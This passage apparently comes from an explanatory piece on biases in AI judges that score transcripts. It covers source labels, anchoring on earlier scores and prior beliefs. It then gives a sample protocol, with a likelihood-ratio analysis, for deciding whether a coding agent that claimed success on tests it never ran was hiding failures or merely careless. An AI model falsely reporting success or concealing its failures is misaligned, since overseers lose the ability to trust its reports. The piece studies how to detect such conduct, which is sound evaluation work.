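A lab can also have a language model score transcripts as a check on its human raters. Office rumours can't influence the model's scores unless someone puts them in the prompt. However, recent studies suggest that AI judges have biases similar to those of human raters, although these vary a lot between models and tasks.

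The evidence on labels is mixed. When Nahar and colleagues showed their comments to three AI judges, the author labels made little difference. But *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites a study in which both people and AI judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written. Chae and colleagues had their ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, score the selections of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to "another language model", regardless of who had made them. Without labels, most of the models' apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers accounted for how good the selections were and how strict the judges were.

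A label can have a much larger effect when the topic is sensitive. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with statements on social and political issues. Without a named source, average agreement was above 90%. When the researchers attributed statements about international politics to "a person from China", agreement from the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner fell by about 24 percentage points.

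Earlier scores can influence AI judges too. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 answers from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from values below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Nothing indicated to the models that the previous score was random, so taking it into account wasn't necessarily a mistake. The note also described the answer as a revision, which may explain part of the effect. Still, a judge that is influenced by an earlier score can't check that score independently.

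In a second test, GPT-4.1 reclassified messages that an older system had labelled wrongly. It corrected 22% of the errors when it didn't see the old label and 11% when it did. A warning to ignore earlier labels prevented the average loss of accuracy on messages the older system had labelled correctly. A similar warning didn't reduce the effect on the numerical scores. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable than adding a warning.

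Beliefs that a model acquired in training are harder to remove. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive various arguments were. In one example, a model gave 1 out of 7 to the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and 6 to the claim that it can't, though neither came with any supporting argument. People gave both claims 1. The researchers tried four prompts, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed, but none solved the problem.

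To test whether beliefs cause such ratings, Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on 1,002 documents that praised an invented person. Its rating of the bare claim that he was smart rose from 1 to 6, though ratings of positive claims rose by only about 1.2 points on average. Many of the models in the study are also small or several generations old, and a judge could reasonably rate true claims as more persuasive. Still, a judge trained on many stories about deceptive AI may well rate an ambiguous transcript as deceptive, just as a person who had read them might.

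Asking for more elaborate answers doesn't necessarily help. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that asking models to attach weights to several probability estimates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

AI judges have an advantage over people because they can read the same transcript many times without remembering it. A lab can have the judge rate each transcript with one model's name, with another's and with no name, and measure how much the name changes the rating. This won't detect a belief about AI models in general, because that belief would affect all three ratings. Agreement between people and an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that both are right.

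### A sample protocol for 200 transcripts

Suppose a lab has 200 ambiguous transcripts in which a coding agent claimed success on a test it never ran. The lab wants to know whether the model hides its failures or just loses track of them. The following procedure combines several of the remedies. Nobody has tested this combination, and the numbers are only a starting point.

1. Before anyone reads the transcripts, a coordinator writes down the two explanations, the questions for readers and the planned analysis.
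2. The coordinator adds 100 transcripts selected by the same rule, 50 from a model trained to hide failures and 50 from a model trained to be careless. The coordinator then removes all model names and earlier verdicts, keeps the system prompts and logs, and shuffles the 300 transcripts.
3. Thirty readers each read 30 transcripts in random order, so that three people read each one. At ten minutes per transcript, this takes 150 hours.
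4. For each transcript, readers estimate how many of 100 hiding agents and how many of 100 careless agents would write something like it. Half the readers answer about hiding agents first. Equal numbers are allowed.
5. Once all these answers are final, readers revisit the 40 transcripts on which they disagreed most. They learn how the lab trained the model, then see the verdict of an AI judge that worked blind, and may revise their answers at each stage. The main analysis uses only the original answers.
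6. At the end, readers guess which model wrote the transcripts and say how common they think deception is among AI agents.
7. An analyst who hasn't read any transcripts compares the 200 with the planted ones.

The lab should look for these signs of failure before it interprets the result.

| Finding | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Readers often guess the model correctly | Blinding failed |
| Readers give similar answers for the two planted models | They can't tell hiding from carelessness |
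| Readers who think deception is common see more of it in the same transcripts | Their beliefs, or their theories of how AI models behave, affect their reading |
| Revised answers follow the AI judge equally often when it is right and wrong about planted transcripts | Readers defer to it |

The analyst counts a transcript as pointing to hiding if at least two of its three readers gave the higher number to hiding agents. Suppose 60% of the hiding model's transcripts, 40% of the careless model's and 104 of the 200 under investigation are counted this way. If the transcripts are independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of hiding is 1.5 to the power of 8, or about 26. A team that started with a 0.20 probability of hiding would raise it to 0.86.

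But the 0.86 figure is valid only if the model behaves like one of the two planted models, and it doesn't closely resemble either. The hiding model's rate would produce about 120 such transcripts and the careless model's about 80, with a standard deviation of about 7. The count of 104 is more than two standard deviations from both. The planted rates are also uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points, because each comes from only 50 transcripts. The lab should report the transcripts as inconclusive and collect more from the planted models before it relies on the 0.86.
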